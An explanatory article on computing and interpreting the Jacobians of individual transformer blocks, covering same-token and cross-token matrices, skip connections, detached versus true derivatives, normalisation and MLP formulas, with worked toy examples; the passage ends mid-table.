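# Jacobian Analysis of Individual Transformer Blocks

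## What a block's Jacobian is

The Jacobian of a transformer block is the matrix of first derivatives of the block's output with respect to its input. Transformers are the neural networks behind large language models, and each consists of a stack of blocks with the same layout but different weights. If a block is a smooth function, multiplying a small change in its input by the Jacobian gives approximately the resulting change in its output. Researchers can therefore use linear algebra to study a trained block near a given input, even though no short formula describes what the block does to every input. They compute Jacobians to learn how strongly a block responds to small changes in its input, and which changes it responds to at all.

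### The parts of a block

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each token that could come next. For every token in the text, the model keeps a vector of d numbers, called the token's residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, d is 4,096. The vector starts as an embedding, which the model looks up for that token, and every block adds something to it. The term "residual stream" is associated with a view of the transformer set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which the stream does no processing itself but carries information between layers.

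A block updates the stream in two steps, called sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens. For each token, it computes a score against that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own parameters. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, also called the feedforward layer, then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to size d. The intermediate vector is usually larger than the stream vector, with 2,048 numbers against 512 in the original transformer.

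Normalisation and the skip connection also affect the derivative. Each sublayer normalises its input before using it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this order, called pre-normalisation, as the most common in current transformers; the original design normalised after each sublayer. In the standard version, layer normalisation, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. The skip connection adds the sublayer's output to the vector already in the stream, so that vector also passes through unchanged.

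Write xᵢ for the stream of token i where it enters the block, mᵢ for the same stream after attention, and yᵢ for the stream where it leaves. The block computes

mᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(Norm₁(x₁), …, Norm₁(xᵢ))

yᵢ = mᵢ + MLP(Norm₂(mᵢ))

The list inside the attention term stops at token i. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so a mask gives every later token an attention weight of zero. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only place where one token's vector affects another's. Normalisation and the MLP handle each token separately.

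### The first-order approximation

Let F be any smooth function from vectors to vectors, x the input at which an analyst wants to study it, and δ a small change to that input. Then

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian of F at x. The entry in row r and column c of J is the derivative of the r-th output number with respect to the c-th input number. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the size of δ. The point x, together with all the activations that follow from it inside the block, is the operating point.

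A made-up block with a single token and a stream of only two numbers, a and b, shows how this works:

F(a, b) = (1.2a + 0.2b², 0.55a² + 1.2b)

Differentiating F gives a Jacobian with rows (1.2, 0.4b) and (1.1a, 1.2). At the operating point a = b = 1, the rows are (1.2, 0.4) and (1.1, 1.2). If the input changes by (0.08, 0.06), the Jacobian predicts an output change of (0.12, 0.16), and the true change, from the formula for F, is about (0.121, 0.164). If the input change is ten times as large, the prediction is (1.2, 1.6) and the true change is (1.272, 1.952), so the error is a hundred times as large.

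J approximates how the output changes when the input changes slightly, so multiplying J by the input does not generally give the output. In the example, Jx is (1.6, 2.3), while F(x) is (1.4, 1.75). J also depends on the operating point. At a = b = 0, the off-diagonal entries are zero, and the toy block stretches every small change by a factor of 1.2.

### A matrix for each pair of tokens

A real block processes a whole sequence. With n tokens it takes in n × d numbers and returns as many, so its full Jacobian has nd rows and nd columns. It is easier to handle as a grid of d×d matrices, one for each pair of tokens, where Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of token i's output with respect to token j's input. For four tokens the grid looks like this:

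| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | J₁₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | J₂₁ | J₂₂ | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | J₃₁ | J₃₂ | J₃₃ | 0 |
| y₄ | J₄₁ | J₄₂ | J₄₃ | J₄₄ |

The matrices above the diagonal are zero because the mask prevents an output token from depending on later input tokens. The matrices on the diagonal are the same-token Jacobians, and those below it are the cross-token Jacobians. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) defines the grid this way for language models, but leaves out the skip connection around the block and writes the two token indices in the opposite order.

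The chain rule shows what each cell contains. Let Aᵢⱼ be the derivative of the attention sublayer's output for token i with respect to xⱼ, and Mᵢ the derivative of the MLP sublayer's output for token i with respect to mᵢ, both with their normalisation included and without their skip connections. With I for the identity matrix, which is what a skip connection contributes,

Jᵢᵢ = (I + Mᵢ)(I + Aᵢᵢ)

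Jᵢⱼ = (I + Mᵢ)Aᵢⱼ for j < i

A change in an earlier token reaches token i only through attention, but it then also passes through token i's MLP, so a cross-token Jacobian of the whole block combines the effects of both sublayers. The same-token Jacobian also depends on context, because changing xᵢ shifts token i's attention weights on all the earlier tokens, and Aᵢᵢ includes that effect. Multiplying out the first formula gives I + Aᵢᵢ + Mᵢ + MᵢAᵢᵢ. Dropping the I leaves the residual Jacobian R, which analysts often prefer to J.

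Analysts work with selected cells because the full grid is so large. In Llama 3.1 8B, each cell has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 500,500 cells on or below the diagonal, and for a single block those cells contain about 8.4 trillion entries.

Some published "Jacobians" cover much more than one block. The "Jacobian lens" in Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the derivative of the final layer's residual stream with respect to an earlier layer's. This derivative includes the effect of every block in between and is averaged over token positions and a thousand prompts.

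### Input directions, gains and output directions

Even one cell is too large to read entry by entry, and the entries can mislead. In the toy example no entry of J exceeds 1.2, yet the input change (0.08, 0.06), which has length 0.1, produced a predicted output change of length 0.2. The singular value decomposition brings this out. It writes any matrix as J = UΣVᵀ, or, in a form that is easier to interpret, as a sum

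J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, …. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are never negative and are conventionally listed from largest to smallest. Since Jvₖ = σₖuₖ, a small change along the input direction vₖ produces a change along the output direction uₖ, with its length multiplied by the gain σₖ.

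For the toy matrix this takes a few lines of arithmetic. The input directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, a matrix whose rows here are (2.65, 1.8) and (1.8, 1.6). Its eigenvalues are 4 and 0.25, and their square roots are the gains.

| Input direction | Gain | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Multiplying J by (0.8, 0.6) gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the first output direction. Multiplying J by (−0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.4, 0.3), which is half the second output direction. Flipping the sign of an input direction also flips the sign of the output, so each pair could also be written with both signs flipped.

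Any other change is a mixture of the input directions. For example, (0.1, 0), a change in the first number alone, has a component of 0.08 along the first input direction and −0.06 along the second. Multiplying these by the gains gives 0.16 and −0.03, and adding the output directions in those amounts gives (0.12, 0.11), which is a tenth of the first column of J, as expected. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that a change with components α₁, α₂, … along the input directions produces an output change of length √(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …). A large gain therefore has no effect on a change that has no component along its input direction.

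Another reason to prefer directions to entries is that the entries depend on the choice of basis. Elhage and colleagues observe that, ignoring normalisation, one could rotate the residual stream and every weight matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. This rotation would change a Jacobian's entries but not its singular values, and its singular vectors would rotate with the stream.

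### What analysts ask, and where the method began

The largest singular value of a block's Jacobian, or spectral norm, measures how strongly the block can respond to small changes in its input. Several measures of rank describe how many directions are involved, which distinguishes a block with one large gain and thousands of tiny ones from a block with even gains. Interpreting the leading directions is harder. A singular vector in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers, and linking it to a word or a concept takes further evidence. All of these findings may hold only at the operating point, and a single Jacobian cannot show whether they hold elsewhere. The toy block, for example, has gains of 2 and 0.5 at one point but equal gains, and so no preferred direction, at another.

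These questions are older than language models. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, trace the use of Jacobians from work on random recurrent networks to a theory of randomly initialised feedforward networks. In that theory, the singular values or eigenvalues of a layer's Jacobian determine whether signals vanish or explode with depth. The analysis of single blocks in trained networks draws heavily on studies of ResNets, which are image classifiers that, like transformers, have skip connections.

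Rothauge and colleagues examined two residual networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, trained to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set. Most singular values of a block's Jacobian, including the skip connection, were close to 1. When they multiplied the skip connection by a different factor, the singular values clustered around that factor instead, which indicates that much of the spectrum reflected the skip connection. The singular values also differed very little between images. This is limited evidence that the Jacobian itself is constant, because two matrices can have the same singular values but entirely different input directions.

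The same experiments showed how much the directions matter. Adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to make the network misclassify an image, grew abruptly near the end of the network, although fewer singular values exceeded 1 there than earlier. By then, the changes had lined up with the top input direction of the last block. Random changes of the same initial size did not line up with it and shrank over the network's final stage.

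In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) excluded the skip connection from the block's Jacobian and called the remaining matrix the "Residual Jacobian". In image classifiers that generalised well, they found that the Residual Jacobians of blocks at different depths shared their leading input and output directions. This alignment was absent before training and in networks trained without skip connections. The results held for Jacobians at training images, but the trend of the top singular values across depth changed at inputs on the boundary between two classes.

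They left transformers to future work, which Aubry and colleagues, including Papyan, took up in more than 30 language models. Findings from image networks don't transfer exactly, because those networks have no causal grid of tokens and a standard ResNet applies a nonlinear function after adding the skip connection. A pre-normalisation transformer applies nothing after the addition, so J = I + R holds exactly for a single token. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, use that identity to compare the two matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. For OLMo, they repeated the measurement on the untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture alone.

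## Choosing which Jacobian to compute

J and R differ only by the skip connection. An analyst also has to decide whether to study one sublayer or the whole block, which tokens to pair, how much context to supply, and whether to hold parts of the block constant during differentiation. Two papers can therefore report different matrices as "the Jacobian of layer 10" for the same model and text.

### Sublayer or whole block

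The whole-block Jacobian gives the combined response of attention and the MLP, but it doesn't separate their contributions. Suppose the stream has only one number. The attention sublayer's derivative is 1, so with its skip connection it doubles a small change. The MLP's derivative is −0.5, so with its skip connection it halves the change it receives. The block's Jacobian is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, and its residual Jacobian is 0. An analyst who looked only at these block-level values would conclude that neither sublayer responds to the change, even though both respond strongly and their effects cancel.

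Inferring the block's behaviour from the sublayers' gains is just as risky. How much the block stretches a change depends on whether the directions attention writes to line up with those the MLP responds to. The MLP's derivative also has to be taken at the value of the stream after attention has added its output.

Another choice is whether to include normalisation in the Jacobian. Jaca and colleagues record activations during an ordinary forward pass of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open-weight reasoning model, then differentiate the attention, MLP and normalisation operations separately. Their MLP gains therefore apply to changes in the MLP's normalised input. If normalisation divides the stream by 10, an MLP with a largest gain of 3 has a gain of at most 0.3 for changes in the stream, leaving aside the learned scale. An MLP can therefore expand changes to its input even when normalisation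 and the MLP together shrink changes to the stream.

### With or without the skip connection

J describes what becomes of a change in the stream, and R describes what the block adds to the stream because of that change. Converting eigenvalues from one to the other is easy, since each eigenvalue of J is one more than the corresponding eigenvalue of R. Singular values follow no such rule. For a small change δ, Jaca and colleagues give the squared length of the result as

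‖Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Rδ‖² + 2δᵀRδ

The last term depends on whether the block's response points along the original change or against it. Suppose a change of length 1 produces a response of length 1, so R has a gain of 1 for that change. If the response points the same way as the change, the change has length 2 after the block. If the response is perpendicular, the length is about 1.41, and if it points the opposite way, the length is 0.

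The leading directions of J and R also differ. When R is small, all of J's gains are close to 1, and its top input directions are approximately the top eigenvectors of R + Rᵀ, which are the changes that the block reinforces most. R's top input directions are the changes that produce the largest response, regardless of its direction.

Measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts in Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice can change a conclusion. They measured the overlap between the 64 leading input directions and the 64 leading output directions of each layer's mean Jacobian, where 1 is complete overlap and 0.016 is chance. For J, the overlap rose from about 0.04 in layer 2 to about 0.70 in layer 29. For R, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. Meanwhile, the ratio of R's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) to J's fell from 0.963 to 0.518. The rise in J's overlap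 therefore tracks the skip connection's growing share of J, and an analyst who computed only J could have mistaken it for something the late blocks had learned to compute.

J is still the right matrix for following a change through several blocks. Because the mask stops information from flowing back to earlier tokens, a token's effect on itself across many blocks is exactly the product of its same-token block Jacobians. Multiplying the R matrices instead would leave out every path that bypasses a block. For cross-token Jacobians of a whole block, J and R are equal, since the skip connection around the block links each token only to itself.

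### Same-token or cross-token

Each same-token or cross-token Jacobian describes the effect of changing one token's stream while the others stay fixed. If several tokens change at once, the predicted change in token i's output is the sum of Jᵢⱼδxⱼ over every changed token j, which requires the Jacobian Jᵢⱼ for each of them.

Analysts of cross-token Jacobians can fix the output token to compare the input tokens that influence it, or fix the input token to compare the output tokens it influences. Aubry and colleagues do both. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead take derivatives from a middle layer to the last and group the matrices by lag, the number of positions between the input and output tokens. They show that averaging over lags preserves effects that stay steady from one token to the next, such as those of a document's topic, and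 suppresses those that fluctuate, such as those of word type. A lag average is therefore a poor choice for studying how a block links one particular word to another.

Some quantities describe the whole grid. Jaca and colleagues estimate the largest singular value of the attention operation's Jacobian for the full sequence, and find that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. It is therefore misleading to compare this value with the largest singular value of a single same-token Jacobian, or with a value from a text of a different length.

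### In its real context or in isolation

Aubry and colleagues keep the same-token Jacobian's dependence on context by differentiating each block as it processes a full prompt.

Fernando and Guitchounts run text samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, through the model and keep only the last token's stream vector at each block. They then pass each vector alone through an isolated copy of the block, at position 0 and without the stored vectors that attention would otherwise read from earlier tokens. Automatic differentiation gives the exact Jacobian of this isolated computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the study needs 32,000 Jacobians, one for each of 1,000 samples at each of 32 layers, and this shortcut avoids including the context in each computation.

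The stream vectors still contain information that earlier blocks added from the context, but within the block under study the token can attend only to itself. The consequences below are inferred from the stated method. Fernando and Guitchounts did not measure their size.

Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, gives a weight of 1 when there is only one score, whatever its value. The weight's derivative is therefore zero, and the parameters that compute the scores do not affect the Jacobian. Fernando and Guitchounts note that the position encoding cancels out, so the result does not depend on position, but with a single token, nothing else about the score can affect the result either.

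Fixing the attention weight at 1 also changes the part of attention that remains. If a head gives the last token a weight of 0.05 on itself in the real text, the isolated copy makes the direct path through the head 20 times as strong. The MLP then receives the token's stream plus attention output from that token alone, instead of from the whole context, so the second normalisation may divide by a different number and different MLP units may be active. The matrix is the exact derivative of the isolated block, but it is evaluated at a different MLP input from the one in the real forward pass.

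The difference can reverse the sign of a derivative. Suppose an attention head acts on streams that each hold one number, with the current token at x = 1 and an earlier token at 3. The current token's score is x, and the earlier token's score is fixed at 2. The softmax weights are then 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 2.46. Raising x slightly increases the current token's value but also moves weight away from the larger value of 3. The second effect is larger, so the derivative with respect to x is −0.12. When the current token is processed alone, its weight is 1, so the output is x and the derivative is 1.

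How much this matters in a trained model depends on how much weight its heads put on the current token and how much the rest of the context contributes. A simple check is to compare the isolated copy's output with the residual stream that the model passed to the next block. If they are far apart, the isolated Jacobian describes a different computation from the one the model performed on the text. Comparisons between layers, or between a trained and an untrained network, are still consistent if every matrix is computed the same way, but they can't be used to measure how training changed the block's attention patterns.

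### True derivative or detached Jacobian

All the matrices so far are true derivatives, in which everything that depends on the input can vary. The alternative is to hold some intermediate values constant. PyTorch, a library for building and differentiating neural networks, does this with an operation called *detach*, which leaves the forward computation unchanged but treats the chosen value as a constant when taking derivatives.

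Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses detachment to turn a model's computation on one text into a set of matrices. This works for many current models because each of their nonlinear operations has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden computes A at the actual input, x\*, holds it constant and differentiates only with respect to the remaining x.

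**Normalisation.** Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. Golden freezes the divisor at its value for x\* and lets only the numerator vary. Apart from the learned scale, the detached Jacobian is then the identity matrix divided by that constant. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54, so the detached Jacobian multiplies every number by 0.283 and gives (0.85, 1.13), which is the normalised vector. The true Jacobian maps (3, 4) to zero, because scaling the vector scales the divisor by the same factor and leaves the output unchanged.

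**Gated activations.** The simplest case is the function swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), also called SiLU, where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) lies between 0 and 1 and works as a gate on x. Freezing the sigmoid leaves a constant times x. Llama's MLP uses a version called SwiGLU, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

SwiGLU(x) = swish(Wx) ⊙ (Zx)

Here W and Z are weight matrices. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the work, freezes the whole first factor and leaves Zx variable. Freezing this factor removes the second term of the true Jacobian, which describes how a change in the input alters the gate.

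**Softmax attention.** Golden freezes the attention weights at their actual values, which leaves a weighted sum of vectors that depend linearly on each token's normalised stream. Jaca and colleagues split the attention response into a term for the change in the weights, which they call nonlinear routing, and a term for mixing with fixed weights. The detached Jacobian keeps only the mixing term. In the example with tokens at 1 and 3, the detached slopes are 0.27 for the current token and 0.73 for the earlier one. They reproduce the head's actual output, 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 2.46, although the true slope for the current token is negative.

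Once all three kinds of operation have their frozen values, the chain rule combines them into one matrix J⁺ᵢⱼ for each pair of tokens, and the output is

yᵢ = J⁺ᵢ₁x₁ + J⁺ᵢ₂x₂ + … + J⁺ᵢᵢxᵢ

The sum has to cover every token up to i, because a same-token detached Jacobian accounts only for the part of the output that comes from token i's own input. The method also needs layers without bias terms, since a matrix multiplied by the input cannot reproduce an added constant.

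Golden tested this from the input embeddings to the final output vector in models including Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 14B. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum matched the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The earlier version reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. The error shrinks as numerical precision increases, as one would expect from an exact identity. Multiplying the true Jacobians by the same embeddings did not come close to reproducing the output. Golden also applies the method to single layers and to their attention and MLP parts, and translates the resulting singular vectors into tokens.

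### Reproducing the output and predicting changes

The detached Jacobian computed at one input gives an exact reconstruction there, but Golden warns that it does not describe nearby inputs and that the Jacobian will be extremely different even a short distance away. The earlier paper's title describes the models as "locally linear", but the later version uses "pointwise", which fits the mathematics better.

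The swish function shows the contrast in one dimension. At x = 2, the frozen slope is sigmoid(2) = 0.88, while the true slope, sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x)), is 1.09. The frozen slope is that of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve, and the true slope is that of the tangent at that point. Near x = −1.28, where the curve has its minimum, the frozen slope is 0.22 and the true slope is 0.

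| | x = 2 | x = −1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual output, swish(x) | 1.76 | −0.28 |
| Frozen slope times x | 1.76 | −0.28 |
| True slope times x | 2.18 | 0.00 |
| Actual change when x rises by 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.001 |
| Change predicted by frozen slope | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| Change predicted by true slope | 0.109 | 0.000 |

The frozen slope reproduces the output but mispredicts how it changes, and the true slope does the opposite. The true Jacobian therefore supports statements about sensitivity, such as which small changes a block amplifies, though Ostrow and colleagues stress that it too is reliable only near its own input. The detached Jacobian supports statements about composition, meaning how much each part of the input contributes to the output when the gates, weights and divisors take their actual values. A large singular value of a detached Jacobian is not evidence that the block is sensitive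 in the corresponding direction. To explain patterns in how the stream grows with depth, Aubry and colleagues write a token's next state as (I + J) times its current state, where J is their true Jacobian without the skip connection. This equation has to count as a simplifying assumption, because the true Jacobian does not reproduce the output.

Golden defends ignoring inputs near the one being analysed because a language model's inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the points between their embeddings never occur as inputs. This argument has some force for a whole model but much less for a single block in the middle of one. The block's input is the sum of what earlier blocks have added to the residual stream. It varies with every text, and researchers often change it deliberately to see what happens.

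### Choosing what to freeze

Detachment was used for attribution before it was used for singular value analysis. Attribution divides a model's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output. To do this, *XAI for Transformers* (2022) detached the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalisation, then multiplied the resulting gradient by the input.

Later attribution work shows there is more than one way to freeze a gated MLP. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) freeze only the sigmoid inside the swish function, let both factors of the product vary, and halve the gradient that passes through the product. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same rules. For example, a single unit that computes swish(a)·b, with a = 2 and b = 3, outputs 5.28.

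| Treatment | Slope for a | Slope for b | Slopes times inputs, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden's freezing | 0 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| Frozen sigmoid with halving | 1.32 | 0.88 | 5.28 |
| True derivative | 3.27 | 1.76 | 11.83 |

Both frozen versions reproduce the output exactly, but one assigns no credit to *a* and the other divides the credit equally. Exact reconstruction therefore does not show which detached Jacobian is correct, and the two will generally have different singular vectors.

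Partial freezing is also possible. *RelP* (2025) applied special rules to normalisation and activation functions in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, but none to attention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead tests freezing only the attention pattern in its averaged, multi-layer Jacobians. This separates what information attention moves from where attention moves it from. The paper's lens gave fairly consistent results across the variants tested on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, though freezing the pattern could make the directions it found more causally effective. These results are weak evidence about how much freezing changes the Jacobian of one block at one input, because the matrices are averages over many texts and blocks.

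Frozen derivatives can predict large changes better than true derivatives. Arora and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They scored each neuron by the difference in its activation between two contrasting sentences, multiplied by a frozen gradient, and kept the highest scorers. They tested this selection in the original model by replacing all other neurons' activations with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. In almost all settings, the frozen gradient did better than integrated gradients, a method that averages true gradients at several points between the two activations. The frozen gradient also needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten.

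This does not contradict the swish example. When x falls from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.76. The frozen slope predicts exactly that, while the true slope predicts 2.18. Replacing a neuron's activation is a similarly large change, so a tangent may predict its effect poorly. However, the experiment concerns gradients through the rest of the model and does not show that a block's detached Jacobian predicts the effect of changing its input in an arbitrary direction.

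### Matching the matrix to the question

The table assumes a real context unless it specifies otherwise.

| Research question | Jacobian to compute |
|---|---|
| What becomes of a small change in a token's stream after one block? | True same-token block Jacobian J |
| What does the block add in response to that change? | True same-token residual Jacobian R |
| Which sublayer produces the response? | True Jacobians of attention and the MLP separately, each with its normalisation and without its skip connection |
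| How does a small change in an earlier token affect this one? | True cross-token Jacobian |
| How much of that effect remains if attention weights cannot change? | Cross-token Jacobian with only the attention weights frozen |
| How does a token's stream affect the same token several blocks later? | Product of the true same-token block Jacobians, with skip connections |
| How do the input tokens make up the output that the block actually produced? | Detached Jacobians for all input tokens, with the freezing rules stated |
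| How would the block respond if the token could attend only to itself? | True Jacobian of the isolated block |

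## The Jacobian of normalisation and the MLP

By the chain rule, the MLP sublayer's Jacobian M is the MLP's Jacobian multiplied by the normalisation's Jacobian. Both have short formulas, which show how much of M's behaviour follows from the architecture, regardless of the weights.

### Differentiating the normalisation

Write r for the root mean square of a vector x, by which RMSNorm divides, and γ for the learned scale. A small constant ε keeps r from reaching zero:

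r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

yₖ = γₖxₖ/r

Changing one entry xⱼ affects yⱼ directly and affects every output through r. The derivative of r with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ/(dr), so the derivative of yₖ with respect to xⱼ is −γₖxₖxⱼ/(dr³), plus γₖ/r when k = j. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) gives the same entries for a scale of one. As a matrix, they are

J_RMS = (1/r) · diag(γ) · (I − xxᵀ/(dr²))

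where diag(γ) has the entries of γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If ε is negligible, dr² is the squared length of x, and the last bracket is a projection: it deletes the part of a change that lies along x and leaves the rest alone. Lei (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*, proves this and describes RMSNorm as a "radial filter".

In the earlier example of x = (3, 4), with γ = 1, the Jacobian is 0.283 times the matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It multiplies the perpendicular vector (−4, 3) by 0.283. A learned scale would stretch the output of the projection, but the Jacobian would still map (3, 4) to zero.

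For LayerNorm, write c for the mean-centred vector, s for its standard deviation and **1** for a vector of ones. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, lists the Jacobian for a scale of one, and with the scale included it is

J_LN = (1/s) · diag(γ) · (I − ccᵀ/(ds²)) · (I − **11**ᵀ/d)

Changes to x along two directions, c and the all-ones vector, therefore have no first-order effect on LayerNorm's output. A change along x itself has none either, because x is a combination of the two. The learned offset is a constant, so it doesn't appear in the Jacobian.

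Lei also bounds the error of the linear approximation for RMSNorm without a learned scale. If the change to x is 5% of x's length, the error is at most 0.8% of the output's length. If the change is 10%, the error is at most 3.7%. These bounds hold in any dimension. The MLP that follows can add further error.

### Gain falls as the stream grows

If a stream vector becomes ten times as long without changing direction, the MLP receives the same input and produces the same output. But M shrinks to a tenth of its size, because r is ten times as large and a change of fixed length therefore turns the vector less.

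Streams tend to grow with depth. Everett analyses randomly initialised networks made only of MLP sublayers, where each sublayer adds an output of roughly constant size, nearly perpendicular to the stream. The stream's squared length then grows by about the same amount at each sublayer, so r grows roughly with the square root of depth and M shrinks by the same factor. In a network of 384 sublayers, r rose from 1 to about 14.5.

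Everett also computed M throughout GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on one fixed prompt, with both random and trained weights. In both cases r rose with depth and M's Frobenius norm fell, although in the trained models r grew mostly in the final blocks. The trained curves also varied with the token examined, so they support the general trend better than any particular value.

Training can offset the effect of a longer stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that later layers can learn larger weights. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that much of the compensation probably comes from the learned scale γ. The length of the stream is therefore a poor substitute for computing M.

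A very short stream vector instead inflates the Jacobian, so Everett left the first block, whose incoming stream is small, out of the GPT-2 curves. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026), which uses normalisation Jacobians to train models, replaces any r below 0.5 with 0.5 to limit the amplification at unusual tokens. This is sensible in training, but an analyst who did the same would underestimate the gain at those tokens.

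### No response along the sublayer's own input

A pre-normalised sublayer uses a token's stream x only after normalising it, so the rightmost factor of its true same-token Jacobian is the normalisation's Jacobian. That factor maps x to zero, so multiplying the sublayer's Jacobian by x gives zero, whatever the sublayer's output. A true Jacobian therefore cannot reproduce the output as a detached one does. For attention, adding the other tokens' contributions still gives zero, because each cross-token Jacobian also maps its own input token's stream to zero.

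The constant ε makes the product of the normalisation's Jacobian and x slightly nonzero. The product is ε/r² times the normalisation's output (excluding any learned offset), or 0.001% of that output when ε is 10⁻⁵ and r is 1.

The sublayer's output still depends on the direction of x, but not on its length. Suppose we add to x a vector of length 1 whose cosine with x is 0.6. The part along x has length 0.6 and produces no first-order response, while the perpendicular part, of length 0.8, can produce one. As Jaca and colleagues note, the skip connection carries the part along x forward. The Jacobian of the sublayer with its skip connection therefore maps x to x.

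Attention is insensitive to changes along x, the stream at the start of the block, so Ax = 0. The residual Jacobian of the whole block, R = A + M + MA, therefore gives Rx = Mx. This is generally not zero, because the MLP is insensitive to changes along m, the stream after attention, and m usually points in a different direction from x.

All of this assumes normalisation at the sublayer's input. Some models, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so M has the Jacobian of that normalisation as an extra factor on the left.

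### The plain MLP, neuron by neuron

Write n for the normalised vector that enters the MLP. In GPT-2 and similar models, the MLP computes

z = W_in n + b_in

output = W_out φ(z) + b_out

where φ is the activation function, applied to each entry of z. A neuron is one entry of the intermediate vector. A small change δ in n changes z by W_in δ, each neuron multiplies its share of that change by the slope φ′ at its current value, and W_out maps the results back to size d. This gives the formula that Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive:

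J_MLP = W_out · diag(φ′(z)) · W_in

The biases don't appear in this formula, but b_in still affects the slopes through z. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it to relate sparse features before and after the MLP, because it takes much less compute than automatic differentiation.

Multiplying out the formula gives one term per neuron:

J_MLP = φ′(z₁)p₁q₁ᵀ + φ′(z₂)p₂q₂ᵀ + …

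Here qₖ is row k of W_in, the direction that neuron k reads, and pₖ is column k of W_out, the direction it writes. Each term is a rank-one matrix, so all its outputs are multiples of pₖ. The weights fix both directions, so only the slope depends on the input.

A neuron's slope can differ greatly from its activation. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, outputs zero at an input of zero but has a slope of 0.5 there, so a neuron at that point adds nothing to the MLP's output but still contributes to the Jacobian. Swish has zero slope at its minimum, at −1.28, so a neuron there contributes to the output but not to the Jacobian. The most active neurons are therefore not always the ones that matter most for small changes in the input.

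The neuron terms resemble a singular value decomposition, but the read directions of different neurons need not be perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of their write directions. Several neurons can therefore combine into one large singular value or cancel each other out. This overlap seems to matter less for the overall size of the matrix. Jaca and colleagues estimated the squared Frobenius norm of each MLP Jacobian by adding the neurons' separate contributions and ignoring the overlap. The estimate was reasonably accurate through most of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and least accurate in the last few layers.

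### Three neurons at two inputs

This example uses a stream of two numbers, an MLP with three neurons and no biases, and the activation function ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU's slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

| Neuron | Reads | Writes | z at (1, 1) | z at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
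| 3 | (0, −1) | (−1.5, 0) | −1 | 1 |

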